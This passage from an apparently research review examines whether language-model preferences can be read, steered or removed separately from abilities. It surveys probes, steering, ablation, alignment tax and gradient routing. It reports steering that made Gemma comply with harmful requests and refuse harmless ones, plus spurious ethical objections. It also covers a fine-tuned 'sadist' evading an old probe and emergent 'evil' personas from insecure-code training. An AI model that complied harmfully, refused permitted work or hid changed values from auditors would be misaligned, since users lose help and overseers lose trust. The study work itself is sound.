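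In a harder test, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist, whose scores on two ability tests stayed within about a point of the original's. The original probe's predictions had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, while a new probe trained on the sadist reached 0.71. An auditor who kept using the old probe would have missed the change. Retraining doesn't always make the original probe fail, though. On a smaller Llama model, a probe still worked to some extent on 11 fine-tuned characters.

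These probes predict a model's own choices, and predicting people's preferences from its activations seems to be harder. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tested this on Ouro, a 2.6-billion-parameter model, using pairs of replies from HH-RLHF. A linear probe identified the reply that a person had preferred 61.5 per cent of the time, and a small nonlinear network did so 64.9 per cent of the time. Always picking the longer reply would have been right 51.8 per cent of the time.

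An earlier version of Kirin's paper reported 95.2 per cent accuracy for another nonlinear reader. The preferred reply always came first in those tests, and the reader had learned to favour the first reply. Swapping the order reduced its accuracy from 94.9 to 19.2 per cent. Averaged over both orders, its accuracy was 64.7 per cent. Gilg and colleagues avoided this problem by randomising the order of the tasks.

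### True and false statements

Gilg and colleagues also gave the models true and false statements that both could reliably tell apart. The preference vector separated the true statements from the false ones by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.3 on Qwen, although nobody had trained it on truth.

The vector may reflect a preference the models have for saying true things, or the probe may have picked up a truth signal because truth happens to go with the tasks the models like. When the researchers told Gemma to act as a compulsive liar, the gap reversed, from 1.9 to −1.84. A fixed truth signal wouldn't reverse, so this favours the first explanation. But the text-embedding probe also reversed when the prompt contained an instruction to lie, so the prompt's wording alone might cause the reversal.

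On either explanation, the vector reflects the model's knowledge as well as its values. A model can't rate "bats are mammals" above "bats are birds" for being true unless it can tell which is true. If it later believed that bats were birds, the scores would change even if it valued truth as much as before. An auditor who saw only the scores couldn't tell a change in values from a change in knowledge.

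### Readable directions that don't steer

The preference vector also changes which task Gemma chooses. Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations for one task's text and subtracted it from the activations for the other's. As they raised the strength from −6 to +6 per cent of the activations' usual size, the chance that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1 to 99 per cent. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose this range after seeing the results, but the effect is too large for that to matter much.

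The same method barely worked on Qwen. The chance of choosing the boosted task moved by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 on Gemma, even though the probe was more accurate on Qwen. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, but much stronger pushes didn't help. Qwen sends each token through only some of its parts, which may make a single direction less effective.

Even within Gemma, the layers where the preference is easiest to read differ from those where it is easiest to change. The probe was most accurate around layer 32, while steering worked best at layer 23. In another test, the researchers gave Gemma the same pair of tasks in the opposite order and copied the activations from the end of that prompt into the original run. Copying them at any one layer between 28 and 34 flipped Gemma's choice more than half the time. From layer 35 onwards, the network had already used the information,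 so copying almost never flipped the choice, although a probe could still read the preference there.

Steering with the preference vector changed more than Gemma's choice between tasks. Pushing all of Gemma's activations in the positive direction raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 per cent. Pushing in the negative direction made it refuse some harmless ones. When the researchers applied the negative push to an ordinary detail in a long business document, Gemma raised an ethical concern about it 49 per cent of the time, though there was nothing to object to. A developer who used the vector to adjust Gemma's task preferences would therefore also change its safety behaviour.

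Studies of other behaviours also find that a direction can be good for detecting a behaviour but less good for steering it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) looked for directions that control which of two conflicting instructions Llama 3.1 8B follows. The direction that best separated the cases steered the model less well than an average of the directions from four separate probes. At one setting of another direction, an automatic check recorded some apparent successes, but 98.3 per cent of the outputs were repetition loops.

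*Representation Without Control* (2026) notes that a readable direction may have no causal connection to what the model does. But failing to steer a model with a direction doesn't prove that the connection is absent. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical questions, adding a fixed vector failed to correct a model's errors, yet erasing the readable direction reduced performance by 3.6 percentage points. The model was using the information, but in a way that adding a fixed vector couldn't improve.

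### How many vectors do the same job?

When steering does work, it is tempting to conclude that the vector is the network's own representation of the preference. Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument against this, mentioned earlier, starts from a linear approximation. For a prompt *x*, adding a vector **v** with strength *α* changes the next-token scores **o** to roughly

$$\mathbf{o}(x) \approx \mathbf{o}_0(x) + \alpha\,\mathbf{J}(x)\,\mathbf{v}$$

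where the matrix **J**(*x*) records how sensitive each score is to each activation. A direction **v₀** that the network ignores has **J**(*x*)**v₀** = 0, so adding it to **v** changes nothing.

The argument is sound for small pushes on a single prompt, but a steering vector has to work on many prompts, and **J** changes with the prompt. Suppose a network has two activations, and its output depends only on the first for one prompt and only on the second for another. Each prompt then has a direction in which a push has no effect, but no direction works for both. The proof requires a direction that has no effect on any prompt. There may not be one, since a language model has far more next-token scores than activations, and a push in any direction could change those scores at least slightly.

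Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of ignored directions from how the activations varied over 200 prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, nearly all the variation was in about 60 of the 4,096 dimensions. However, activations from 200 prompts can't vary in more than 200 dimensions, so most of the space would have shown no variation in any network. A network may also respond strongly to a change in a direction where its activations rarely vary.

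Measurements on Qwen 2.5 3B suggest that the network responds to vectors perpendicular to a steering vector about as strongly as to the steering vector itself. Researchers steered the model towards formality and measured how far the next-token scores moved, then added a perpendicular vector of the same length and measured again. The first step moved the scores by 43.7 and the second by 40.9. For truthfulness, the figures were 113.1 and 118.2.

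Replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the scores further than adding a perpendicular vector did. On Qwen, adding the perpendicular vector had between 0.67 and 0.73 times the effect of the replacement. Geometry alone predicts a ratio of about 0.71, or 1/√2, because adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 moves the activations by 1, while replacing one vector of length 1 with another roughly perpendicular to it moves them by √2. The ratios for Llama were lower, between 0.47 and 0.68, so something more than geometry may be involved there.

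The main evidence for equivalence is that the perpendicular vectors barely changed classifier ratings of the five traits on average. In another test, though, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 standard deviations. Small differences are also weak evidence of equivalence, because a classifier that measures a trait poorly will find small differences between almost any two sets of texts. A convincing test would first show that steering has a large effect on the same measure, and then that the difference between the two vectors' effects is too small to matter.

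The results suggest that two vectors can make a model about equally formal while changing its next-token scores in quite different ways. This is more worrying for separating preferences from capabilities than exact equivalence would be, because the two vectors could have different effects on the model's knowledge. If they were exactly equivalent, their side effects would be identical and it wouldn't matter which one a developer used.

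Other evidence suggests that steering vectors are not unique. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extracted vectors using seven types of prompt. The vectors often pointed in different directions, but none clearly worked better than the others. All seven had the intended effect on average, though they often had the opposite effect on individual examples. Steering worked better when the training examples gave similar directions, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also found. A preference that takes different forms in different situations may not correspond to a single direction.

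### Why a linear match is not enough

Some theorems about language models do guarantee that different networks will have closely related internal representations. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, study models in which the probability of the next token *y* after a text *x* has the form

$$p(y\mid x) \propto \exp\left(\mathbf{f}(x)\cdot\mathbf{g}(y)\right)$$

Here **f**(*x*) is the list of final-layer activations and **g**(*y*) is a vector for the token. Standard language models fit this description. Suppose two of them have the same number of dimensions and give every next token the same probability after every text. Suppose also that the activations and the differences between token vectors extend in every dimension, which the researchers call the diversity condition. Then the activations of one model are an invertible linear transformation of the other's:

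$$\mathbf{f}(x) = \mathbf{M}\,\tilde{\mathbf{f}}(x)$$

The token vectors differ by a matching transformation that cancels **M** in the dot product, so the probabilities stay the same. Marconato and colleagues extend the result to models with different numbers of dimensions and to models that fail the diversity condition. In those cases, only the part of the activations that affects the predictions has to match in this way, and the rest can differ in any way.

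If a linear probe can read a preference from **f**, a suitably adjusted probe can read it equally well from **f̃**. Marconato and colleagues prove a more general result: certain linear properties hold either for all models with the same predictions or for none of them. The predictions of real models never match exactly, so the theorem applies to them only approximately.

A linear transformation can change the angle between two directions. Suppose one model's activations are (*k*, *u*), for knowledge and preference, and a second model behaves identically but has activations (*k* + *u*, *u*). Raising knowledge by 1 moves the activations by (1, 0) in both models. Raising preference by 1 moves them by (0, 1) in the first model and (1, 1) in the second. The directions for knowledge and preference are thus perpendicular in the first model and 45 degrees apart in the second, so perpendicular directions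 are poor evidence that a network keeps preferences separate from knowledge.

Steering is also harder than reading when researchers know the hidden concepts only up to a linear transformation. As with the rotated generator in the knowledge and preference example, a probe can recover both concepts by combining the learned coordinates, but steering along one coordinate changes both concepts. To undo the mixing, a researcher would need, for each concept, pairs of texts known to differ only in that concept.

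### Learning from what changes

Sparse shift autoencoders can separate the concepts without those pairs, under certain conditions. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, start with pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts but not in all of them. If activations represent concepts linearly, the change in the activations, **δ**ᶻ, is a linear function of the changes in the concepts, **δ**ᶜ:

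$$\boldsymbol{\delta}^z = \mathbf{A}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}^c$$

Any concept that stays the same within every pair drops out. The autoencoder learns to compress each change into a short code and rebuild the change from that code, with a limit on the code's average number of non-zero entries.

Suppose half the pairs differ only in tone and the other half only in facts. A code with one entry for tone and another for facts needs one non-zero entry per pair. A mixed code, with entries for tone plus facts and tone minus facts, can rebuild the changes just as well but needs two, so a limit of one non-zero entry per pair rules it out. Joshi and colleagues prove that, with the limit set to the true average number of changes, the method recovers every concept that varies, up to order and scale. Adding one learned vector to the activations then changes one concept.

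The proof requires that no two concepts always change together, though they may be correlated. It also requires that the changes are continuous and point in enough different directions, and that the activations have room to represent every changing concept separately. Preference data might not meet these conditions. If the answers annotators preferred were always both warmer and more accurate than the ones they rejected, the method could not separate warmth from accuracy.

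The researchers tested the method on Gemma 2 2B and compared it with a standard sparse autoencoder trained on much more data, as well as with a linear probe that had access to the concept labels. They scored each method by MCC, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Standard sparse autoencoder | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs with two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
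| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The first row is the most encouraging. Correlated concepts can inflate MCC, but the standard autoencoder was subject to the same correlation and scored far lower. The labelled probe did much better on sycophancy and refusal, which are closer to the preferences developers want to control, so a developer who has labels for those behaviours should probably use them.

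The learned vectors also transferred well. A vector for translating English into French, learned from words for occupations, worked on words for household objects, where the standard autoencoder's vectors did no better than simple baselines. When the researchers gave the code more entries than there were concepts, identification, as measured by MCC, got substantially worse, but steering became more accurate. They mostly judged steering by how closely the steered activations matched those of a text with the intended change, which doesn't show whether the model kept its other abilities.

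### Removing the preference vector

If a network's preferences depended on a single direction, deleting it should disrupt the network's choices. Gilg and colleagues tried this on Gemma by removing the preference vector's component from the activations of every token. Gemma made the same choice in 98 to 99 per cent of pairs, even when they removed the vector at layer 23, where steering worked best. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75 to 96 per cent the same.

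In Gemma, the vector can be used to read and steer the model's preferences, but deleting it barely changes the model's choices, so a developer who deleted only this vector would constrain the model very little. The most likely explanation is that other directions carry the same information. After removing the vector, the researchers trained a new probe on what was left, and it predicted preferences for new tasks on familiar topics almost as well as the original. Its predictions for unfamiliar topics were much worse, so the original direction generalized better to them. Gemma's activations have 5,376 dimensions, and deleting a larger group of them might have changed more choices.

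### Subjects, languages and code

None of these studies removed a whole set of parts and checked what else broke. *Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) did this for areas of knowledge instead of preferences. It examined 939,008 neurons in three models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and measured how active each neuron was on four academic subject areas. A neuron equally active on all four would have 25 per cent of its activity on each. A neuron counted as strongly selective if one subject accounted for more than 60 per cent.

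The researchers found no such neurons, although a linear probe could identify the subject from the activations more than 85 per cent of the time. They then switched off the 2 per cent of neurons most selective for each subject and compared the damage with that from switching off the same number at random. They could not remove one subject without also damaging the others. The average damage to the subject itself was never more than 2.4 times the average damage to the others.

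Languages and computer code gave a very different result. When the researchers compared English, Spanish, Chinese and code, between 0.65 and 1.14 per cent of neurons were strongly selective for one of them. Switching off the neurons for one made the model much worse at predicting that kind of text but barely affected the others. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of the correct next token typically fell by a factor of about 29 in the targeted language or code.

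The neuron sets for different languages and code overlapped by less than 0.3 per cent, and even those for academic subjects overlapped by less than 1.7 per cent. Each neuron's shares add up to 100 per cent, so one that ranks high for biology is unlikely to rank high for history as well. Small overlaps therefore don't show that a set is detachable, which has to be tested by removing the set and seeing what breaks.

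A further test changed the picture for code. The researchers gave the models 150 school mathematics problems written in English, from GSM8K, with different neurons switched off. These are the percentages they solved:

| Neurons switched off | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
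| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Scores were 16 to 24 percentage points lower after switching off the code neurons than after switching off randomly chosen ones. With only 150 problems, differences of a few points could be chance, as the rise in Qwen's score after random removal shows, but this effect is too large and consistent for that. The code neurons had seemed detachable because removing them hardly affected the models' ability to predict ordinary text. That test alone would have missed a serious loss of mathematical ability, and it could also miss a similar loss after removing neurons that seemed to hold only a preference.

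### Are preferences more like subjects or languages?

Armstrong and colleagues didn't study preferences, so their results can only suggest what to expect for preferences. They think the difference comes from the training data. Chinese text and computer code use different tokens from English prose, so training on them adjusts largely different neurons. Biology and physics questions share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so training on them adjusts many of the same neurons.

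If that is right, most preferences should behave like academic subjects. Flattering and honest answers use mostly the same English words, as do detailed and brief ones. Such preferences could be easy to read from a network's activations without having neurons of their own. This fits the result when Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector, though they removed a direction rather than a set of neurons. A preference with its own stock phrases, such as a standard refusal, might be easier to isolate.

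But Armstrong and colleagues compared existing models without varying the training data, so their explanation is untested. Preference training also usually comes after pretraining and uses far less text, and it might change a network in a more concentrated way. They also searched only individual neurons. The small networks trained to report motion or colour looked modular only after a linear change of coordinates. Preferences and abilities could be separate in a language model in a similar way, and searching one neuron at a time would miss this.

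## Does changing a model's preferences leave its abilities unchanged?

Developers seldom change a model by switching off its neurons. They usually train it further or steer it, then rerun a set of ability tests. If the scores fall, they call the loss an alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as a difference in scores:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{before}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{after}})$$

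Here Φ is the model's score on a chosen set of tests, and *θ* stands for its weights before and after safety training.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 10,000 safety examples, first by imitation and then with DPO. Its score on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, rose from 44.8 to 95.5. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, fell 12.4 points, from 64.3 to 51.9. The drop on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was only 1.4 points, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the test. The starting model had already been through post-training, and these figures leave out any loss from that earlier stage.

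### What a test score misses

Unchanged test scores don't prove that a model kept all its abilities after preference training, because most tests count correct answers and ignore confidence. Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right and gives each answer an 80 per cent probability of being right. It is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. If preference training pushed every probability up to 99 per cent, the score would still be 80, but the probabilities would overstate how often the model is right.

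Tests that take one answer per question can also hide a loss of diversity. Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time. After training, it always solves the first but solves the second only one time in ten. Its average score rises from 50 to 55 per cent. With ten attempts at each problem, though, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the tuned model would fail all ten attempts at the second about a third of the time, leaving a reranker no correct answer to choose.

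Rare skills barely affect an average benchmark score. If one question in a thousand is about Old Norse grammar, a model could forget the whole subject and lose only a tenth of a percentage point. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) explain in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that small differences in scores are also hard to interpret. They cite one analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were highly saturated, with the leading models' scores close together. In another, only 16 per cent of 445 benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

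Finally, a refusal gets the same mark as a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, a test of hard factual questions, Sun and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 1.9 before safety training and 0.3 after. It scored 3.3 with a training method designed to protect its abilities. The safety examples are unlikely to have taught it the answers, so some of the change in scores probably reflects how readily it attempted the questions. A developer could check by showing the model well-answered examples, or by briefly training it on other questions, as in the log 21 example.

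### Why training in a preference can destroy information

Sometimes a preference interferes with learning. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) considers a predictor that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease or whether a chatbot's answer is acceptable. Developers train the predictor with a loss, a penalty that depends on the reported probability *p* and the actual outcome. The loss is a strictly proper scoring rule if a predictor that believes the probability is *q* can minimise its expected loss only by reporting *p* = *q*. The standard example is log loss, which is −log *p* if the outcome occurs and −log(1 − *p*) if it doesn't.

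A developer who thinks a missed disease is worse than a false alarm can build that preference in by multiplying the two penalties by weights *w₁* and *w₀*. The best report then becomes

$$p = \frac{w_1 q}{w_1 q + w_0(1-q)}$$

If a missed disease has a weight of 1 and a false alarm has a weight of 2/3, a predictor that estimates a 40 per cent probability of disease reports 50 per cent. This does no harm by itself, since anyone who knows the weights can recover the original estimate from the report.

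The harm comes from limits on learning. Finite data, limited model size and early stopping all make it costly to learn fine distinctions between cases. Gans represents training as a choice of how widely to spread the predictor's beliefs *Q* around the overall rate of the outcome:

$$\min_Q \; \mathbb{E}[H(Q)] + C(Q)$$

*H*(*q*) is the lowest expected loss at belief *q*, and *C*(*Q*) is the cost of learning. Widely spread beliefs are more informative because they separate likely cases from unlikely ones.

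The main theorem has two conditions. First, building in the preference must reduce the benefit of more informative beliefs, which means that the new *H* minus the old *H* is convex. Second, it must be possible to rank the two trained predictors by how informative they are. When both hold, the built-in preference causes a mean-preserving contraction, in which beliefs move towards the overall rate while their average stays the same.

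Gans's proof uses the fact that each predictor does at least as well on its own training objective as the other predictor would. Adding these two inequalities cancels the learning costs. If the predictor with the built-in preference is the more informative one, the combined inequality contradicts the first condition.

Better-separated beliefs never hurt someone who chooses the best action for each belief. Under these conditions, the preference-free predictor is therefore at least as good for every decision, including the one the developer's built-in preferences were designed for.

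Suppose 40 per cent of patients have a disease, missing a case causes 3 units of harm, and treating a healthy patient causes 2. Treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 40 per cent. A predictor with no built-in preference puts half the patients at 20 per cent and half at 60, and treating the second group gives an average harm of 0.70 per patient. If building in the preference narrows these estimates to 30 and 50 per cent, the average harm rises to 0.95. Changing the threshold cannot reverse this increase, because a quarter of the patients in the 30 per cent group now come from the original high-risk group, and the output does not identify them.

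However, the theorem depends on the overall size of the weights. For log loss, Gans shows that the first condition holds only if neither weight is above 1. Weights of 1 and 2/3 meet it. Weights of 1.5 and 1 are in the same ratio and so express the same preference, but they reverse the effect, and the beliefs would, if anything, spread out. This is because larger penalties give the predictor more reason to put effort into learning. The theorem is a good warning about weakening the incentive to learn, but it doesn't show that preferences destroy information in general.

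### When built-in preferences help

The theorem also assumes that people use probabilities well. Gans cites a study of radiologists who often overrode confident AI predictions with less accurate judgments of their own, even though they knew the predictions were well calibrated. To allow for this, Gans adds an attention penalty proportional to the number of bits of information in the prediction. People can either accept the penalty and act on the prediction or ignore it.

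In the disease example, the preference-free prediction carries about 0.125 bits of information and the contracted one about 0.030. The average total cost per patient then depends on the price of attention:

| Attention price per bit | Preference-free predictor | Built-in preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 1.20 (ignored) | 1.10 |

Building in the preference is better when the penalty for processing each unit of information exceeds the decision value lost divided by the amount of information people no longer have to process. Here that threshold is 0.25/0.094, or about 2.7. At a penalty of 5, doctors ignore the preference-free predictor completely but still use the simpler one with the built-in preference.

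This reversal happens only if users can't simplify the output themselves. As Gans points out, a designer could train the predictor without preferences and then display a few risk categories or a recommendation. That would save users' attention without losing information during training.

The theory applies directly to reward models and safety filters that estimate whether an answer is acceptable. For generators, Gans uses separate arguments. If the reward matches true quality and the goal never changes, tilting the generator towards the reward can't make it worse. If the goal might change, a system that finds the best possible answer after learning the goal beats a strongly tilted generator. But in this comparison the first system searches every answer, while the tilted generator only draws a sample. Tilting never reduces an answer's probability to zero, so the same exhaustive search would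 also succeed with the tilted generator. In practice, though, tilting may make the best answers for a new goal so rare that none appear among the 16 a reranker chooses from.

### Cutting a preference adapter in two

If preferences and abilities were separate within a trained adapter, a developer could keep one part and discard the other. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, tried cutting adapters by the strength of their components. Singular value decomposition writes any change to a weight matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

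$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \sigma_i\,\mathbf{u}_i\mathbf{v}_i^{\top}$$

The number *σᵢ* is the strength of pattern *i*. The head is the 16 strongest patterns, and the tail is the remaining 48. Across 12 combinations of model, training method and data, training produced a few dominant patterns and many weaker ones.

To find out what each part does, they used DPO to train two adapters on artificial tasks with answers a program could check. One training set favoured short, direct solutions, and the other favoured working through several steps. They then attached the whole adapter, the head or the tail to the original model. The tests covered familiar tasks, unfamiliar tasks and "trap" tasks that catch shortcuts or overthinking. These are the percentages of correct answers with standard wording:

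| Adapter | Part attached | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 16.1 | 8.6 | 32.9 |
| Direct | Whole | 22.6 | 6.3 | 50.6 |
| Direct | Head | 0.7 | 4.8 | 21.2 |
| Direct | Tail | 15.7 | 8.9 | 31.9 |
| Step-by-step | Whole | 21.0 | 1.3 | 46.0 |
| Step-by-step | Head | 2.6 | 17.5 | 45.4 |
| Step-by-step | Tail | 15.9 | 8.3 | 29.9 |

The tail alone barely changed the model, while the head alone changed it a great deal but didn't reproduce what the whole adapter had learned. The direct adapter's head reduced the score on familiar tasks almost to zero, and adding the tail raised it to 22.6 per cent. The two parts interact, so their separate effects don't add up to the effect of the whole adapter. Some of the head's failures could also be formatting errors, since the scoring accepted only an exact answer after a fixed marker.

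Swapping tails between the two adapters gave a similar result. Each mixed adapter behaved much like its head alone, differing by about 3 percentage points on average. The mixed adapters differed from the whole adapters their heads came from by 11 and 18 points, so a tail from another training run was a poor replacement for the original.

Zhang and colleagues also restricted the adapter to its head or its tail after every training step. With only the head, the step-by-step model averaged 19.8 per cent on familiar tasks, compared with 13.9 for the untrained model and 32.5 for full training. On unfamiliar tasks it averaged 2.3 per cent, below the untrained model's 6.8. With only the tail, every average matched the untrained model's to four decimal places, which suggests that the restriction stopped the model from learning anything. The head alone therefore isn't enough to match full training,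 but the experiment provides little evidence about what the tail could learn.

### Ability scores under steering

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, so developers can undo it completely, but it can reduce the model's abilities while it is on. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, built steering vectors for five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They tested 14 models, and in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers to a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion to the steering strength.

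Pushing the activations by up to 20 per cent of their usual size left nine of the 11 models tested on MMLU within 1 point of their normal score, and the largest loss was 2.25 points. At 40 per cent, the base version of Mistral 7B lost 4.65 points and the base version of Qwen2.5 7B lost 5.20.

The drop in score also depended on how they built the vector. When they combined ten sparse-autoencoder features instead, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost 3.40 points with a 20 per cent push in one direction and 3.45 in the other. These similar losses fit better with a general disturbance to the network than with a change in knowledge. If the vector had only added or removed knowledge, we might expect one direction to help. Many vectors can have the same effect on behaviour, so a developer may be able to find one that does less damage.

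MMLU scores can stay stable despite severe damage, though. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards and away from six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones. For every persona except the one that invents facts, MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5 per cent, even when the steering was strong enough to make the models' writing incoherent. MMLU only requires choosing between options, so it probably doesn't detect errors that build up over a long answer. Perplexity didn't reliably reveal the problem either, and IFEval scores declined only after the writing had started to break down.

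Steering a smaller part of the network reduced the damage. In each model, Izawa and colleagues found three attention heads that contributed strongly to all six personas. Attention heads are small components that move information between words. The researchers compared steering these heads with the usual method of steering the whole stream of activations, and measured how much of a trait each could produce while keeping a coherence score of at least 80 out of 100. For humour in Qwen, the average trait score was 60.7 with the three heads and 17.8 with the usual method. Steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama.

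Switching off the heads in Qwen sharply weakened personas requested in the prompt, while coherence and MMLU scores held steady. Removing randomly chosen heads didn't have this effect. This is better evidence of a detachable part than the Gemma result, because deleting the preference vector hardly changed Gemma's choices.

Harmful traits were harder to separate from the models' abilities. Steering the heads to push the models towards safety-related personas such as evil sometimes reduced MMLU and IFEval scores more than the usual method did. The researchers suggest that harmful behaviour relies partly on the same circuits as factual reasoning and following instructions. In two larger models, the relevant heads were spread over several layers, so finding a small set to steer may get harder as models grow.

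### Changing one value can change others

Ability tests also say nothing about a model's other preferences. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, measured whether changing one value shifts others with it. Their data set contains 29,568 combinations of a scenario, a value and an action. A model rates the actions before and after an intervention, and the researchers calculate how its support for each of ten values changed in each scenario. They then correlate these changes for every pair of values and combine the correlations into one measure of coupling:

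$$\text{nVAT} = \frac{\lVert R\rVert_F}{\sqrt{10}}$$

*R* is the table of correlations, and ‖*R*‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Researchers used example prompts to strengthen security, or to weaken power, stimulation or hedonism, in four language models. On a scale from −1 to 1, the change in the target value ranged from 0.18 in the wrong direction to 0.83 in the intended direction. The coupling measure stayed between 0.09 and 0.15. Conformity, tradition and security were often among the most strongly coupled values.

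These numbers are evidence of weak coupling. As written, the formula can't give a result below 1, because it includes each value's perfect correlation with itself, so the reported figures presumably leave those self-correlations out. If that is the only difference, the typical correlation between two values is about 0.04. Coupling was also about as strong when the target moved the wrong way as when it moved far in the right direction, so it doesn't seem to increase with success.

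Other values can change even when coupling is low. If an intervention raised support for tradition by a similar amount in every scenario, the correlations could be close to zero even though the model had become much more traditional. An audit would therefore also need to measure the average change in each value. High coupling isn't necessarily harmful either, since a developer might be glad if a model that became more honest also became fairer.

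### From a narrow skill to broad values

Training a model in a skill can also change its preferences. In emergent misalignment, which researchers reported in 2025, training on a narrow task changes a model's values much more broadly. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) give the example of a model trained to write insecure code, which can then adopt a coherent "evil" persona in unrelated conversations. They attribute this to directions in the network's activations that organise whole sets of dispositions and let the model select a persona to suit the context.

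On this account, the training examples are evidence about what kind of character would write them. Training may fit the examples more easily by shifting the model slightly towards a malicious character than by teaching it a new habit that applies only to code. That shift affects every conversation in which the model uses the same directions.

Insecure code is not a pure test of skill, however, because giving someone dangerous code without warning them also shows a disregard for their interests. The training data therefore arguably contains a preference that nobody labelled. This makes the effect easier to explain, but it doesn't help a developer much, because an adapter trained to add a skill could still change what the model prefers while the module labelled "preferences" stayed the same.

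### Can training avoid the tax?

One possible cause of the alignment tax is interference, where training adjusts weights that other abilities also use. Sun and colleagues designed a method to reduce it. During training, the gradient of a loss gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase that loss fastest. They compute gradients for a small set of ability examples and remove their directions from the safety gradient **g**:

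$$\tilde{\mathbf{g}} = \mathbf{g} - \sum_j (\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{u}_j)\,\mathbf{u}_j$$

The vectors **u**ⱼ are perpendicular to each other, have length 1 and span the ability gradients. A small step along the adjusted safety gradient leaves the ability losses almost unchanged, because the step is perpendicular to the ability gradients. This holds only for small steps, so the method recalculates the ability gradients every few steps.

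They compared this with ordinary safety training on two models, using imitation followed by DPO in both cases. StrongReject and WildChat measure safety, and the other tests measure ability:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, projected | Llama before | Llama, ordinary | Llama, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| WildChat | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
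| IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| SimpleQA | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |

On Qwen, the projected training avoided almost all the loss on IFEval and kept nearly the same level of safety. On Llama, it recovered about 60 per cent of the loss but gave up some safety. We can't tell from these results whether a better method would have avoided this trade-off. Projection also didn't protect every ability, since Qwen's MMLU score was lower with it than without it.

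This is why the choice of examples matters. In a test using DPO alone on Qwen, ordinary training reduced the SimpleQA score from 3.33 to 1.57. The score was 1.94 when training protected a direction based on helpfulness examples, and 3.17 when the direction was based on truthfulness examples. A developer who forgot to include examples of a rare skill would have no reason to expect the method to preserve it. Updating the directions during training also mattered, since keeping the original ones throughout left the score at 1.50.

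In Gans's theory, a built-in preference can stop a predictor from learning a distinction. Projection can't fix this, because the predictor never gained the ability that projection would protect. This is a greater concern for reward models and safety filters, which learn to judge answers during preference training, than for generators, which learn most of what they know before that training.

Some drops in test scores come from the preference itself. A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious will answer fewer virology questions, however carefully its developers train it. It may still be able to answer them but prefer not to.

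## Can separation be built in during training?

Armstrong and colleagues searched trained language models for neurons that held a single academic subject, and found none they could remove cleanly. A developer who controls the training can instead choose some weights in advance and make the model learn the subject there. This avoids having to find a boundary later, but someone has to label the training data. Most experiments so far have used labels for knowledge, such as "virology", rather than preferences.

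### Gradient routing

The basic method comes from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The developer sets aside some weights as a removable module, often by adding extra neurons to the network.
2. The developer labels the training examples that belong to a target topic.
3. The whole network processes each example, and the training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss as usual.
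4. If the example has the target label, only the module's weights change. Otherwise, training proceeds normally.
5. After training, the developer deletes the module.

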